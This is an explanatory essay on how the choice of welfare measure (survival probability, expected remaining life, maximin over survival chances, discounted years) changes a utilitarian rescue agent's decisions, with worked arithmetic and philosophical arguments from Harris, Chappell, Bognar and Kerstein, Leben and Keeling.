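# Choosing a welfare measure for a utilitarian AI agent

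## How the measure of welfare enters a utilitarian choice

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories according to which people ought to promote everyone's welfare as far as possible, and a given amount of welfare is equally valuable whoever enjoys it. Welfare, or well-being, means what is good for a person. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who gave the theory its classic form in the late eighteenth and the nineteenth century, thought that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Many later utilitarians reject this account of welfare but accept the rest of the theory.

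A person can live by a rough version of utilitarianism without settling what welfare is, but a designer who wants an artificial agent to choose on utilitarian lines must settle it, because the agent needs numbers. Suppose a rescue robot can go first to an adult or a child. If it measures welfare only by whether each person lives, it may go to the adult, who is easier to save. If it counts how many years each person stands to live, it may go to the child. Only the welfare measure differs between the two cases, since the robot has the same facts and adds up the numbers in the same way.

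### The decision rule

A welfare measure is a rule that assigns each person a number for how well an outcome goes for them. The utilitarian decision rule is to choose the act with the greatest expected sum of everyone's welfare. "Expected" has a technical sense here: Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, define the expected utility of an action as the probability of each possible outcome times its value, summed over the outcomes. For an act *a*, then, the agent computes

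V(a) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x | a) × wᵢ(x)

where *x* runs over the possible outcomes and *i* over the people affected, p(x | a) is the probability of outcome *x* if the agent does *a*, and wᵢ(x) is the welfare of person *i* in that outcome. The agent works out V for every act open to it and takes the act with the highest figure.

One can total everybody's welfare within each outcome and then average over the outcomes, or find each person's expected welfare and then add across people. Both orders give the same result. The legal scholar Matthew Adler calls this rule "simple utilitarianism". The second order is easier for a machine because it requires only the probabilities of what might happen to each person, not the probability of every combination of what might happen to everyone.

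Most utilitarians do not want people to make this calculation routinely. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online introduction to the theory, separates a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) from a decision procedure (how one decides what to do), and warns that constant calculation is error-prone and risks paralysis. An agent that computes V still uses the sum as its decision procedure. This approach appeals to engineers because, as the philosopher Christopher Grau (2010) points out in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, Bentham's version of the theory turns right and wrong into a matter of numerical calculation.

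### What the designer has to supply

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves splits textbook utilitarianism into an account of well-being, a method of adding it up and the instruction to maximise the result. Adler's framework also treats probabilities and the way a decision-maker handles uncertainty as separate components. A designer who keeps the instruction to maximise therefore has to supply predictions, a welfare measure, a rule for adding up welfare and a treatment of risk.

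Predictions are the probabilities p(x | a). They can be wrong without anyone having made a moral mistake, and some formal versions of the theory allow for this. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), an action plan satisfies the utilitarian principle if the agent can rationally believe that it creates at least as much utility as any ethical alternative. A plan based on a reasonable forecast can therefore satisfy the principle even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

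The welfare measure supplies the numbers wᵢ(x). Adler's framework can use a measure based on people's experiences, the satisfaction of their preferences or a list of objective goods, as long as it allows comparisons between people. *Lessons from economics* distinguishes utility as a person's well-being from utility as a number that represents what the person prefers. A programmer who fits a preference function to data and then adds it up across people assumes that the two are the same.

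Once welfare has been measured, the rule for adding up ranks the resulting list of numbers against other lists. Utilitarians rank the lists by their sums. Greaves remarks that the classical utilitarians said very little to justify summing in particular, and the habit has spread to computing. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) observe in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* that computer scientists use the sum of utilities as their measure of social welfare "often without reflecting" on other ways to think about social good.

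A welfare measure is separate from the rule for adding welfare up, though the two are easily confused. Suppose two designers agree that rescue would give a child 74 more years and an adult 24, and that a year is equally good for both. One designer counts all the years equally, while the other counts the child's years double because the child has had less life so far. They share a welfare measure but disagree about how to add welfare up. A programmer could reproduce the second designer's choices by doubling the child's years inside the measure. The agent would behave identically, but anybody auditing the code would conclude that the programmer thought a year twice as good for a child as for an adult. Roff (2020) draws the same distinction in *Expected Utilitarianism*, where she says that maximising utility requires both an account of what utility consists of and a rule for counting it. She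 finds a similar structure in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by pursuing a reward signal and whoever designs the reward decides what the agent will treat as good.

Finally, the designer has to decide how the agent should treat risk. An agent that maximises expected value is indifferent between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the example of choosing between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 50% chance of saving 150. The first option saves 100 lives in expectation and the second saves 75, so the agent would choose the first, even though it will probably save nobody. A more cautious designer might reject that choice but agree about everything else.

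### The two-victim case

In the following case, only the welfare measure varies, while the predictions, the plain sum and the use of expected values stay fixed. An agent can go first to an adult of 60 or to a child of 6, and each person's chance of survival depends on that choice. The adult will live 24 more years if she survives, and the child will live 74 more if he does. These figures are made up for easy arithmetic.

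| Act | Adult's chance of survival | Child's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the adult first | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Go to the child first | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The survival measure, for example, gives 1 to each person who survives and 0 to each who dies. Going to the adult first yields 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 expected survivors, and going to the child first yields 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the agent goes to the adult first.

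Now suppose the measure is expected remaining life, the number of years a person can be expected to live after the choice, allowing for the chance that they don't survive. Going to the adult first yields a total of 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 74 = 21.6 + 7.4 = 29.0 years. Going to the child first yields 0.2 × 24 + 0.6 × 74 = 4.8 + 44.4 = 49.2 years, so the agent goes to the child first.

The table does not show whether the two people's fates are linked. Going to the adult first might always save exactly one person, who is the adult nine times in ten. If the fates are independent, the agent loses both people 9% of the time and saves both another 9%. The expected number of survivors is 1.0 either way, so the utilitarian decision rule treats the two situations alike. Someone who finds it especially terrible to lose both people objects to how the rule treats risk.

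The choice is also the same whether the agent counts remaining years or whole lifetimes. Including the 60 years and the 6 years already lived adds 66 to both totals, making them 95.0 and 115.2, so the gap between the acts is still 20.2 years. Past years can change the choice only under a different rule for adding up welfare, such as the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

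### The tipping ratio

Let A be what the adult gains by surviving and C what the child gains, on whatever measure the designer chooses. Going to the adult first has an expected value of 0.9A + 0.1C, and going to the child first has an expected value of 0.2A + 0.6C. Going to the adult first raises the adult's chance of survival by 0.7 and lowers the child's by 0.5, so the agent should switch to the child only if 0.5C is greater than 0.7A, which means C must be more than 1.4 times A.

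That figure of 1.4 is the tipping ratio, above which the child goes first. On the survival measure, the child's survival is worth as much as the adult's, so the ratio is 1 and the adult goes first. On expected remaining life, the ratio is 74 to 24, or about 3.1, so the child goes first. Any other measure on which both people gain by surviving affects the choice only through the ratio of those gains. A designer unsure whether the child's survival is worth two or three times the adult's doesn't need to settle the question for this choice, because both figures are above 1.4. The AI textbook at artint.info recommends this kind of check, called sensitivity analysis, to find out how much a disputed utility matters to a decision.

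The tipping ratio depends only on the survival chances, so it changes when the predictions change. If the child's chance when the agent goes to him first were 0.3 instead of 0.6, going to the adult first would lower the child's chance by only 0.2. The tipping ratio would rise to 3.5, and even an agent that counted years would go to the adult first. At 0.9, the ratio would fall below 1, and the agent would go to the child first under either measure. With the other three chances unchanged, the two measures lead to different choices when the child's chance if helped first is between about 0.33 and 0.8. That range is broad, but an agent with poor forecasts could easily misjudge whether the chance falls within it.

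Grau discusses a similar case from the 2004 film *I, Robot*. A robot saves the detective Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival, instead of a young girl, who has an 11% chance. Grau considers whether the robot miscalculated, given the girl's long life ahead, her likely capacity for joy and the people who would grieve for her. If whichever person the robot leaves is certain to die, the tipping ratio is 45 to 11, or about 4.1, so the girl would need more than 160 years left to outweigh a man with 40. Years alone therefore cannot reverse the robot's choice, and the objection that it miscalculated has to rest on the joy and the grief. Grau thinks this objection is a bit of a stretch, and takes Spooner's real complaint to be that the robot calculated at all.

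### Whether the measures conflict in practice

In the two-victim case, the measures lead to different choices because the person with more years ahead is less likely to survive a rescue attempt. Real emergencies may not be like that. Savulescu and his co-authors describe two patients who need the last ventilator, a 52-year-old who is otherwise well and a 68-year-old with lung disease. The younger man is likely to live longer if he survives, and in their illustration he also has a 90% chance of recovery, compared with 10% for the other patient, so an agent could use either measure and still give him the ventilator.

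Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) looked for the conflict in hospital data in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*. They simulated several rationing protocols on 3,707 adult admissions that had needed ventilators in a New York hospital system. With one ventilator for every two patients, priority by age band saved about 29 more lives and about 3,400 more years of life per thousand patients than a lottery did. New York's own guidelines, which ignore age, saved about 13 more lives and about 416 more years per thousand than the lottery. The protocol that saved the most lives also saved the most years of life because younger patients were more likely to survive. Of patients under 25, 93% survived, compared with 50% of those over 85.

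So the choice of measure can make no difference in a given setting, and it is worth checking whether it does before arguing about which measure to use. The finding does not apply to every rescue, however. The simulation included no children, and it concerned a treatment for which younger patients tend to have better prospects. In a fire or a flood, a small child can have worse prospects than an adult, being less able to get out or to survive until help comes.

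### Where such rules might guide machines

Designers and critics have discussed sums of this kind for several types of machine. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) lists self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and decision support in medicine and bureaucracies as systems that may have to trade some lives against others. Work on cars has moved from crash dilemmas towards everyday risk management, and it rarely relies on a plain sum alone. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a route planner that weighs total risk alongside protection of the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and a limit on the risk to any one person. The choice of measure may also be restricted. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Germany's ethics commission on automated driving advised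 in 2017 that crash algorithms should not rely on people's personal attributes, which would seem to exclude a count of remaining years based on age. People can also ask a language model for advice on such a choice, although it has no written welfare formula to inspect. These examples do not show that any deployed system chooses by a welfare sum, and the two-victim case does not assume that one does.

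*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) gives the most explicit example, though only in simulation. Its rescue vehicle moves about a grid containing hazards and victims, each of whom has a deadline. To score a state, the utilitarian agent adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, then subtracts 100 for each death and further amounts for time and exposure to hazards. It makes a detour to an extra victim if the state just after the pick-up would score higher than the present one. In the paper's illustration, the detour saves one person, but the victim whom the user had assigned to the agent runs out of time. This failure comes from the agent's predictions, which leave out deaths after the pick-up. The welfare measure, separately, ignores age, since a rescue adds 100 points and a death subtracts 100 whether the victim is 6 or 60. Time and hazards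 aside, the formula values the two survivals at a ratio of 1, as the survival measure does, and in the two-victim case it would favour the adult.

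## Probability of survival as the measure

The survival measure gives 1 to each person who lives and 0 to each who dies, so a person's expected welfare is their probability of survival. The agent ranks acts by the sum of everyone's probabilities.

That sum equals the expected number of survivors even when one person's survival depends on another's. With two people, let *b* be the probability that both survive. Each person's chance of survival is *b* plus the chance of being the only survivor. Adding the two chances counts *b* twice, which is correct because two people survive in that outcome. For instance, suppose the child in the two-victim case can live only if the adult does. Going to the adult first then saves both 10% of the time and only the adult 80% of the time. The expected number of survivors is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.0, the same as the sum of their individual chances, 0.9 + 0.1.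 The same reasoning applies to any number of people.

The designer also has to choose the time at which survival is measured. Everybody dies eventually, so "survives" has to mean "is alive at some later time". A victim who dies of her burns after ten days counts as 1 if that time is a day after the injury and as 0 if it is a month after.

Once the designer has fixed the date, the measure counts only whether a person is alive on it. It ignores age, the years a survivor has left, how good those years will be, and any injury short of death. Suppose that a fast way of freeing the adult gives her a 0.90 chance of survival, but she would lose both legs, while a slower way gives her a 0.89 chance and leaves her unharmed. An agent that only counts survivors chooses the fast way. Age and injury can still affect its choices indirectly, because they help to predict who will live. For example, the agent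 may put a frail man of 85 last because his chances of survival are poor.

### Harris's argument for counting lives

These omissions look like defects, but some philosophers think that an agent choosing whom to save ought to ignore at least the number of years each person has left. The bioethicist John Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, defended that position against health economists who wanted to spend money where it would buy the most quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by health. His objection applies equally to unweighted years. It can be set out in five steps:

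1. Each person matters as much as any other, and a society owes everyone the same concern and respect.
2. The value of a life is chiefly its value to the person living it, and almost everything that a person values depends on staying alive.
3. People who want to go on living therefore all have something equally important at stake, however long they have left.
4. Each life counts for one, so more lives count for more. To leave out someone who could have lived is to value that person's life at zero.
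5. Rescuers should therefore save as many lives as they can, and not as many years of life.

Harris illustrates the conclusion with seven patients who will all die without treatment. Six would gain one year each, and the seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as each of the other treatments. George's operation yields more years for the money, so a health service that maximises QALYs would pay for it. Harris says this sacrifices six lives for one, although on his figures the same money would treat only five of the others. He accepts that each patient would rather have seven years than one. But that preference is about the patient's own life, and holding it does not commit the other six to agreeing that George should live and they should die.

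He also argues that anyone who values life-years as such should want a larger population, since more people would live more years. A defender of QALYs might reply that only existing people count. Harris answers that people must then be what matters, so it matters who gets the years. But a designer can restrict the sum to the people in the emergency and still count how long each will live.

In *Brief response*, Alan Williams (1987) replied for the economists that a given improvement in health is equally valuable whoever receives it, and that it should go ahead unless it prevents a greater improvement for somebody else. Both he and Harris thought they were treating people equally, but Harris gave equal weight to persons and Williams to improvements in health.

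Harris's position differs from the survival measure in two ways. He thinks a few extra hours or days may not be worth having and lets the patient decide, so a survival the patient does not want would not count as 1 on his view. He also sets an age limit, which Savulescu (2025) explains in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*. Harris holds that people have an equal claim to be saved until they have had a "fair innings", which he originally put at about 70 years. Both victims in the worked case are younger than that, so the limit does not affect it.

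Savulescu also takes Harris's egalitarianism to require tossing a coin between one sailor and five, as the philosopher John Taurek proposed. But Harris wrote in 1987 that in a disaster our first duty is to save as many lives as possible. Savulescu's reading still raises a doubt about the fourth step. If equal respect means showing no preference, it is not obvious why the larger group should automatically be saved. The step has little support apart from the claim that leaving people out values their lives at zero.

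A designer who applies Harris's conclusion to the two-victim case, where the acts offer different odds and neither is certain to save anybody, must also assume that a 0.6 chance of saving a person is worth 0.6 of a life saved. The best reason to accept this assumption comes from repeated cases. In 100 such emergencies, with 200 victims, agents that always went to the adult first would save about 100 people, and agents that always went to the child first would save about 80. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible has reason to prefer the adult-first policy. But a person could agree that every life counts for one and still object that this policy leaves nearly every child to die.

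### Chappell's reply

Richard Yetter Chappell (2015), in *Against “Saving Lives”*, argues that the phrase "saving lives" hides the fact that rescuers postpone deaths, some for much longer than others. In his main example, a hospital has enough of a drug to treat either Alice, who would live 20 more years, or both Brian and Cody, who have cancer and would live five more years each. The survival measure favours Brian and Cody by two to one. Chappell would treat Alice, because she stands to lose 20 years, compared with 10 for the two men together.

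Chappell accepts Harris's first step, that everyone deserves equal concern, but disputes what follows from it. Harris had borrowed an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a parent has one dose of medicine left and two children with the same disease, which is killing one and only making the other uncomfortable. A parent who tossed a coin for the dose would not be showing equal concern. Chappell concludes that equal concern means giving equal weight to equal interests, which requires looking at how much each person stands to gain or lose. A longer extension of life is normally a greater benefit, so treating one extra year for one person as equal to twenty for another gives the first person's interests far too much weight.

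On this view, Harris confuses the worth of a person with the worth of a particular extension of life to that person. Alice, Brian and Cody matter equally, but the drug could still do one of them more good than another, and a doctor who treats Alice need not think that she matters more. Chappell finds the same confusion in a remark by the bioethicist Dan Brock, who imagined a disabled patient arguing that she, like anyone else, will lose everything if she dies. Chappell answers that "everything" is not a fixed quantity, because a person with a better or longer future has more to lose.

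Harris holds that saving life normally comes before improving it, because being alive is a precondition of nearly everything else. Dworkin's example compares a death with a discomfort, so Harris could defend his view by accepting the parent's choice and still insisting that all deaths are on a par. But he has already admitted that a few hours of life may be worth nothing, and his view implies that a short extension counts for as much as fifty years once the patient decides it is worth having. A blog post called *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) points out that, on Harris's principle, postponing the deaths of two 90-year-olds by a month is more important than giving a teenager many decades.

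The claim that everyone who wants to live has the same amount at stake has a second weakness. Harris allows that a person can place no value on their own life. Savulescu observes that, if so, people can presumably also value their lives to different degrees. The strength of the wish to live would then vary between people, and might vary with age. Harris's claim holds only if the wish is equally strong in everyone who has it, or if there is a reason to ignore the differences.

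Chappell's reply assumes that what is at stake for a person is the good life they would miss, not how strongly they want to live. If a dying woman of 90 wants her last month as desperately as a teenager wants his future, Chappell will say that the teenager has more to lose, and Harris will ask who is entitled to tell her so. The reply also assumes that one can compare a year of one person's life with a year of another's. Chappell's argument does not fully justify his preference for Alice, but it does establish that equal respect for persons does not by itself require an agent to score every survival as 1.

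### Counting people and years together

Perhaps an agent should count both the people it saves and the years of life they gain. Greg Bognar and Samuel Kerstein take this view in *Saving Lives and Respecting Persons* (2010). If rescuers save five people for two years each, they preserve five persons and ten person-years, and Bognar and Kerstein believe that both have value according to reflective common sense.

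Bognar and Kerstein reach this position by asking what it means to respect a person. In one of their cases, a single dose of a drug can go to either a patient of 20 with many years ahead or a patient of 70 with only a few. Most people would give it to the younger patient. Yet two familiar accounts of respect, one based on the equal worth of autonomous persons and the other on Kant's idea that persons have a dignity beyond comparison, seem to require giving each patient the same chance. Bognar and Kerstein propose a different account. People who respect a valuable painting or a stand of ancient sequoias try to protect it from harm. Similarly, they argue, respecting persons who want to live means preserving them as far as possible, provided that nobody is treated merely as a means. They can therefore reply to Harris that a rescuer can regard all persons as equal in worth and still care how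 long each of them goes on existing.

The simplest way to build both quantities into a measure is to credit each survivor with a fixed *k* years, in addition to the years they will actually live. When *k* is zero, the agent counts only years, and as *k* grows very large, its choices approach those it would make under the survival measure. Saving Alice scores *k* + 20 and saving Brian and Cody scores 2*k* + 10, so the agent saves the two men if *k* is more than 10. The same arithmetic gives a threshold for other cases, including one of Chappell's in which a rescuer can give either a young adult ten more years or nine very elderly patients one more year each.

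| Choice | Fewer survivors, more years | More survivors, fewer years | Credit above which the agent saves more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, or Brian and Cody | 1 person, 20 years | 2 people, 10 years | 10 years |
| George, or five other patients | 1 person, 7 years | 5 people, 5 years | 6 months |
| Young adult, or nine elderly patients | 1 person, 10 years | 9 people, 9 years | 1.5 months |
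| Child first, or adult first | 0.8 expected survivors, 49.2 years | 1.0 expected survivors, 29.0 years | 101 years |

If a designer sets the credit high enough for the agent to choose Brian and Cody, the agent will also choose the nine elderly patients, even if each of them would gain only a few weeks. But in the two-victim case, the credit would have to be longer than almost any human life before the agent went to the adult first, because doing so saves only 0.2 more people in expectation and loses 20 years.

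Chappell thinks that the number of people helped has no value of its own. If every year is worth the same to whoever lives it, valuing numbers just means valuing the spread of a fixed benefit over more people, and he sees no reason to want that. Giving priority to people who have had less would favour the young adult. Choosing the nine elderly patients would produce a smaller total benefit and give it to people who have already had more.

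Suppose some years are worth more than others. Many people would rather give five years to each of six patients than six years to each of five, although both options provide 30 years. Chappell suggests that they are thinking of the sixth patient, for whom five years might be transformative, while one year more or less would change little for the others. If the number of people helped were what mattered, it would be better still to give one year to each of thirty patients. Many people would think that worse, since a year may be too short to accomplish much. Nobody wants to give one extra second to each of a billion people, though that adds up to more than 30 years. Bognar and Kerstein could dismiss a second as too trivial to count, but they could hardly say the same about a year. They can reply that the number of people helped is only one consideration among several, and that others may outweigh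 it in the case of the nine.

Chappell does allow one reason for giving short life extensions to many people. A person who suddenly faces death may place great value on a few months to settle their affairs and say goodbye. This benefits the person, so a fixed credit for it belongs in the welfare measure. Chappell rejects a credit for the number of people helped that reflects no benefit to anyone. Such a credit would belong in the rule for adding up welfare.

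To treat Alice, Harris would have to give up the premise that everyone who wants to live has the same amount at stake, though he could still hold that persons have equal worth. To side with Brian and Cody, Chappell would have to give up the premise that equal concern means weighing interests by their size, or find some benefit to the two men that counting years leaves out. Bognar and Kerstein avoid both extremes, but if Chappell's cases persuade them, they must give up the claim that helping more people is valuable in itself.

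### Leben's algorithm

All of these arguments concern what to count. An agent can also keep the survival measure and change what it does with the numbers. The philosopher Derek Leben made such a proposal for driverless cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It draws on John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair rules are those people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Rawls thought that people in this position would use the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst result is best. Leben's car applies this rule to chances of survival:

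1. For each act open to it, the car estimates everyone's probability of survival and finds the lowest.
2. It compares these lowest figures and picks the act for which the figure is highest.
3. If acts tie, it sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest. If no figures remain, it chooses at random.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) bases the probabilities on survival rates among people of similar age and size. If one in a hundred of them survived being hit at 50 miles per hour, and 95 in a hundred survived at 10, the car would use 0.01 and 0.95. He regards these figures as measures of both life and health. He adds a separate measure of opportunity to account for lasting disabilities, based on how much less often people with a given condition take part in ordinary activities such as having a career or a family. He thinks there is no correct rate for trading health against opportunity,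 so he applies maximin within each person's life as well as between people.

His book also revises the third step. Leben had previously thought that the machine should set aside every copy of a tied figure. Suppose two acts would give three people (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2). Removing all the ones leaves only twos on each side, so the machine would rank the acts equally, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. Leben now removes only one copy from each side, a procedure called leximin, which favors the first act. The number of people affected can now matter when those at the bottom are equally badly off. If one act would leave one person at the lowest figure and another would leave five there, leximin chooses the first.

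In the two-victim case, going to the adult first leaves the child with a 0.1 chance, and going to the child first leaves the adult with a 0.2 chance. Since 0.2 is higher, Leben's procedure sends the agent to the child first. Expected remaining life favours the same act, but Leben's procedure does not take age into account. If the victims swapped ages and kept the same chances, an agent that added up remaining years would change its choice, but one that followed Leben would not.

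The procedure can lead to many avoidable deaths. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post summarising the paper, gives an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, and each has a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves, it hits a wall, and the passenger has a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car does not endanger has a 0.99 chance. The lowest chance is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so it brakes. Summing the chances of survival gives 0.99 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.19 expected survivors for braking and 0.01 + 4 × 0.99 = 3.97 for swerving. Braking raises the lowest chance by four percentage points but results in almost three fewer expected survivors, and the car would still brake if there were four hundred pedestrians. It would swerve if the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped. According to the post, Leben responds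 that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that maximin may look more attractive to people who really imagine not knowing who they will be.

Geoff Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, questions whether people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose maximin at all. Rawls's parties are dividing up primary goods, which are things anyone would want whatever else they wanted. Keeling notes that survival is plausibly a primary good, but it is not obvious that a *probability* of survival is one. The parties are choosing between gambles on whether they will live. A person with an equal chance of being any of the five would survive about 24% of the time if the car brakes and 79% of the time if it swerves. In the two-victim case, the same person would have a 50% chance if the agent goes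 to the adult first and 40% if it goes to the child first. On this version of the veil, someone who cares only about surviving would choose the plain sum of probabilities over maximin. Leben rejects such averaging because it allows gains to many people to outweigh the suffering of one, but that is an objection to the gamble's result and does not show that a probability of survival is a primary good.

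Keeling also appeals to the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C. Under the continuity axiom, some risk of C is small enough to be worth taking to get A instead of B. People seem to reason this way when they cross a road to buy something they want. A strict maximin chooser never takes the risk, because C would then be the worst possible outcome, however unlikely.

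Keeling points out that if the machine could predict exactly who would live and die, it would save the larger group under leximin. In the car example, perfect prediction would normally reduce the small chances of survival to zero. Braking would then leave four people at zero and swerving would leave one, so the car would swerve. Leben's procedure protects the passenger only because the car's predictions are uncertain and its estimates for two nearly hopeless situations differ slightly. Crash statistics are unlikely to be accurate enough to justify a decision based on so small a difference.

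Leben accepts that a designer could use quality-adjusted years in the procedure instead of probabilities of survival, though the car would then need personal data about everyone on the road. Surprisingly, if the procedure uses expected years, even without adjusting for quality, the agent in the two-victim case goes to the adult first under maximin. This is because the lowest figure is the child's 7.4 expected years if the agent goes to the adult first, and the adult's 4.8 if it goes to the child first.

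| Measure | Choice by plain sum | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Adult first | Child first |
| Expected remaining life | Child first | Adult first |

Maximin gives priority to whoever has the lowest number, and old people have low numbers when only future years count. If the designer also counted the years each victim has already lived, the child would have the lowest total under either act, and an agent following maximin would go to him first.

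## Expected remaining life as the measure

A person's expected remaining life is their chance of surviving the emergency multiplied by the years a survivor would then live on average. That average is itself a sum of probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of surviving the emergency, and let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the chances that a survivor is still alive one, two, three years later. Then

E = p × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

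If a survivor were certain to live exactly 24 more years, the first 24 chances would be 1 and the rest 0, so the formula would give 24*p*, the adult's figure in the two-victim case.

The survival measure uses only *p*, so it ranks dangers by how many people they kill. Counting the years of life lost changes the ranking. Bhargava and Berkey observe in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that road collisions are the leading cause of death among children, teenagers and young adults. They argue that if the years a victim loses matter, collisions plausibly deserve more moral concern than many of the most fatal diseases.

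### Reading the years from a life table

An agent can take the chances s₁, s₂, s₃ from a life table, which starts with 100,000 births and lists how many people are still alive at each age. In the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, 91,080 of 100,000 girls reach the age of 60 and 82,374 reach 70. A woman of 60 therefore has a chance of 82,374 / 91,080, or about 0.90, of living another ten years. Her chance is 0.71 of reaching 80, 0.33 of reaching 90, and 0.03 of reaching 100. Her chances of reaching each birthday from her 61st onwards add up to 24.23. People die on average about halfway between birthdays, so adding half a year gives 24.73, which matches the life expectancy printed in the table.

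The same table gives a boy of 6 another 70.35 years. With these figures in place of the invented 24 and 74, going to the adult first gives 29.3 expected years and going to the child first gives 47.2, so the agent still goes to the child. But the table describes the general population, and people whose lungs were damaged in a fire may die sooner. An agent that knows about such injuries should lower the chances of surviving later years as well as *p*.

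The American table is a period table, so it applies one year's death rates to the rest of a person's life. It takes the boy's chance of dying at 70 from men who were 70 in 2023, although he will not be 70 until the 2080s. A cohort table follows people born in the same year and uses projected death rates for the years they have yet to live. *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026), from Britain's Office for National Statistics, gives a woman aged 26 in 2026 another 58.0 years on the period basis and 62.6 on the cohort basis. For a girl born in 2024, the figures are 83.3 and 90.2.

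Cohort figures are better predictions if death rates keep falling, but they require a guess about how fast the rates will fall. The ONS explains in a 2023 guide that experts decide how long past trends will continue, and that the results will inevitably be wrong to some extent. The 2026 projections use an eventual fall in death rates of 1.1% a year at most ages, which gives a boy born in 2024 a life expectancy of 86.9 years. With a fall of 0.5% a year, his life expectancy would be 83.5 years, and with 1.9% it would be 91.2.

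This uncertainty has a limited effect on a rescue agent's choice, which depends on the ratio between two people's remaining years. The cohort basis adds about 8% to both the newborn girl's years and the 26-year-old woman's, so the girl has 1.44 times as many years as the woman on either basis. The designer mainly has to avoid mixing the two bases, for example by taking the child's years from a cohort table and the adult's from a period table.

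### Longer-lived groups

If the agent uses a life table, differences in life expectancy between groups also affect its choices. In the American table, a woman of 40 has 42.64 years left and a man of 40 has 38.59. Suppose the agent can try to save only one of them, with a 0.60 chance of success for the woman and 0.65 for the man. It expects to save 25.6 years by helping her and 25.1 by helping him, so it chooses her, although it would be more likely to succeed with him. If the chances were equal, it would even choose a woman of 63 over a man of 60.

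Income has a larger effect than sex. According to The King's Fund, an English health charity, men's life expectancy at birth in 2022–24 was 73.2 years in the most deprived tenth of areas in England and 83.6 in the least deprived tenth. Women's was 78.3 and 86.4. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the gap at birth between countries can exceed 25 years. Illness can matter more than any of these, since a patient with one year to live counts a fortieth as much as a healthy person with forty.

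The argument for using data such as sex and postcode is that an agent meant to produce as many years of life as it can will produce fewer if it ignores information about how long people will live. The agent also prefers the child to the adult only because a life table lists more remaining years for people aged 6 than for people aged 60. A designer who accepts that inference has to explain why a similar inference from sex or postcode is unacceptable.

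One possible explanation is that age predicts who will live longer much more reliably than sex does. In the American table, about 98% of 6-year-old boys are still alive 24 years later, so the child will almost certainly live for more years than the adult is expected to have left. But many men outlive women of the same age. The ONS notes that group averages leave out a person's own habits and history. A man also belongs to many groups, so his expected years depend on whether the designer uses a table that sorts people by sex, district or occupation.

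A better table would answer that objection, but not the objection from injustice. People in deprived areas die younger partly because of bad housing, dangerous work and poor medical care. If an agent sends help to them last because they die younger, more of them will die, their life expectancy will fall, and the next table will give the agent a stronger reason to put them last. A utilitarian can have the agent's predictions include the resentment and mistrust this would cause. But these count against the policy only if people find out about it, and the poorer victim's complaint does not seem to depend on whether they do.

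The designer could instead use one standard table for everybody, based only on age. The Social Security Administration has published suitable unisex life expectancies alongside its separate ones for men and women. A standard table would not change the choice in the two-victim case, because the child's remaining years are between 2.8 and 3.5 times the adult's for every combination of sexes in the American table, well above 1.4. It can change the choice in near ties. For example, it would send the agent to the man of 40 with the 0.65 chance instead of the woman with 0.60, which would save about half an expected year less.

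That seems acceptable if it avoids ranking people by sex or income, but illness is harder to deal with. If the table ignores it, the agent counts decades that a woman with terminal cancer will not have. The designer could use the standard table for social groups and adjust it for diagnosed diseases. But heart and lung disease are more common among poor people, so the adjustment would bring back some of the difference in life expectancy between rich and poor. Whatever the designer decides, the standard table is not purely a prediction, because it leaves out known differences for the sake of fairness. The designer should explain this in the documentation, or an auditor will mistake the numbers for bad forecasts.

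### Discounting later years

So far a year in the distant future has counted for as much as next year. Economists often discount future benefits, which means that they give them less weight the further away they are. At a constant rate *r*, a year of life that begins *t* years from now has a weight of about e^(−rt), and *n* certain years are worth

(1 − e^(−rn)) / r

In the two-victim case, with the 24 and 74 years treated as certain, discounting gives these results:

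| Yearly discount rate | Adult's 24 years | Child's 74 years | Ratio | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.0 | 74.0 | 3.08 | Child first |
| 1.5% | 20.2 | 44.7 | 2.22 | Child first |
| 3% | 17.1 | 29.7 | 1.74 | Child first |
| 6% | 12.7 | 16.5 | 1.30 | Adult first |

The choice changes at a discount rate just under 5%, where the ratio falls to 1.4. Higher rates bring the ratio closer to 1, because most of the child's extra years come after the adult's have ended and so count for little. A heavily discounted count of years therefore leads to the same choices as the survival measure.

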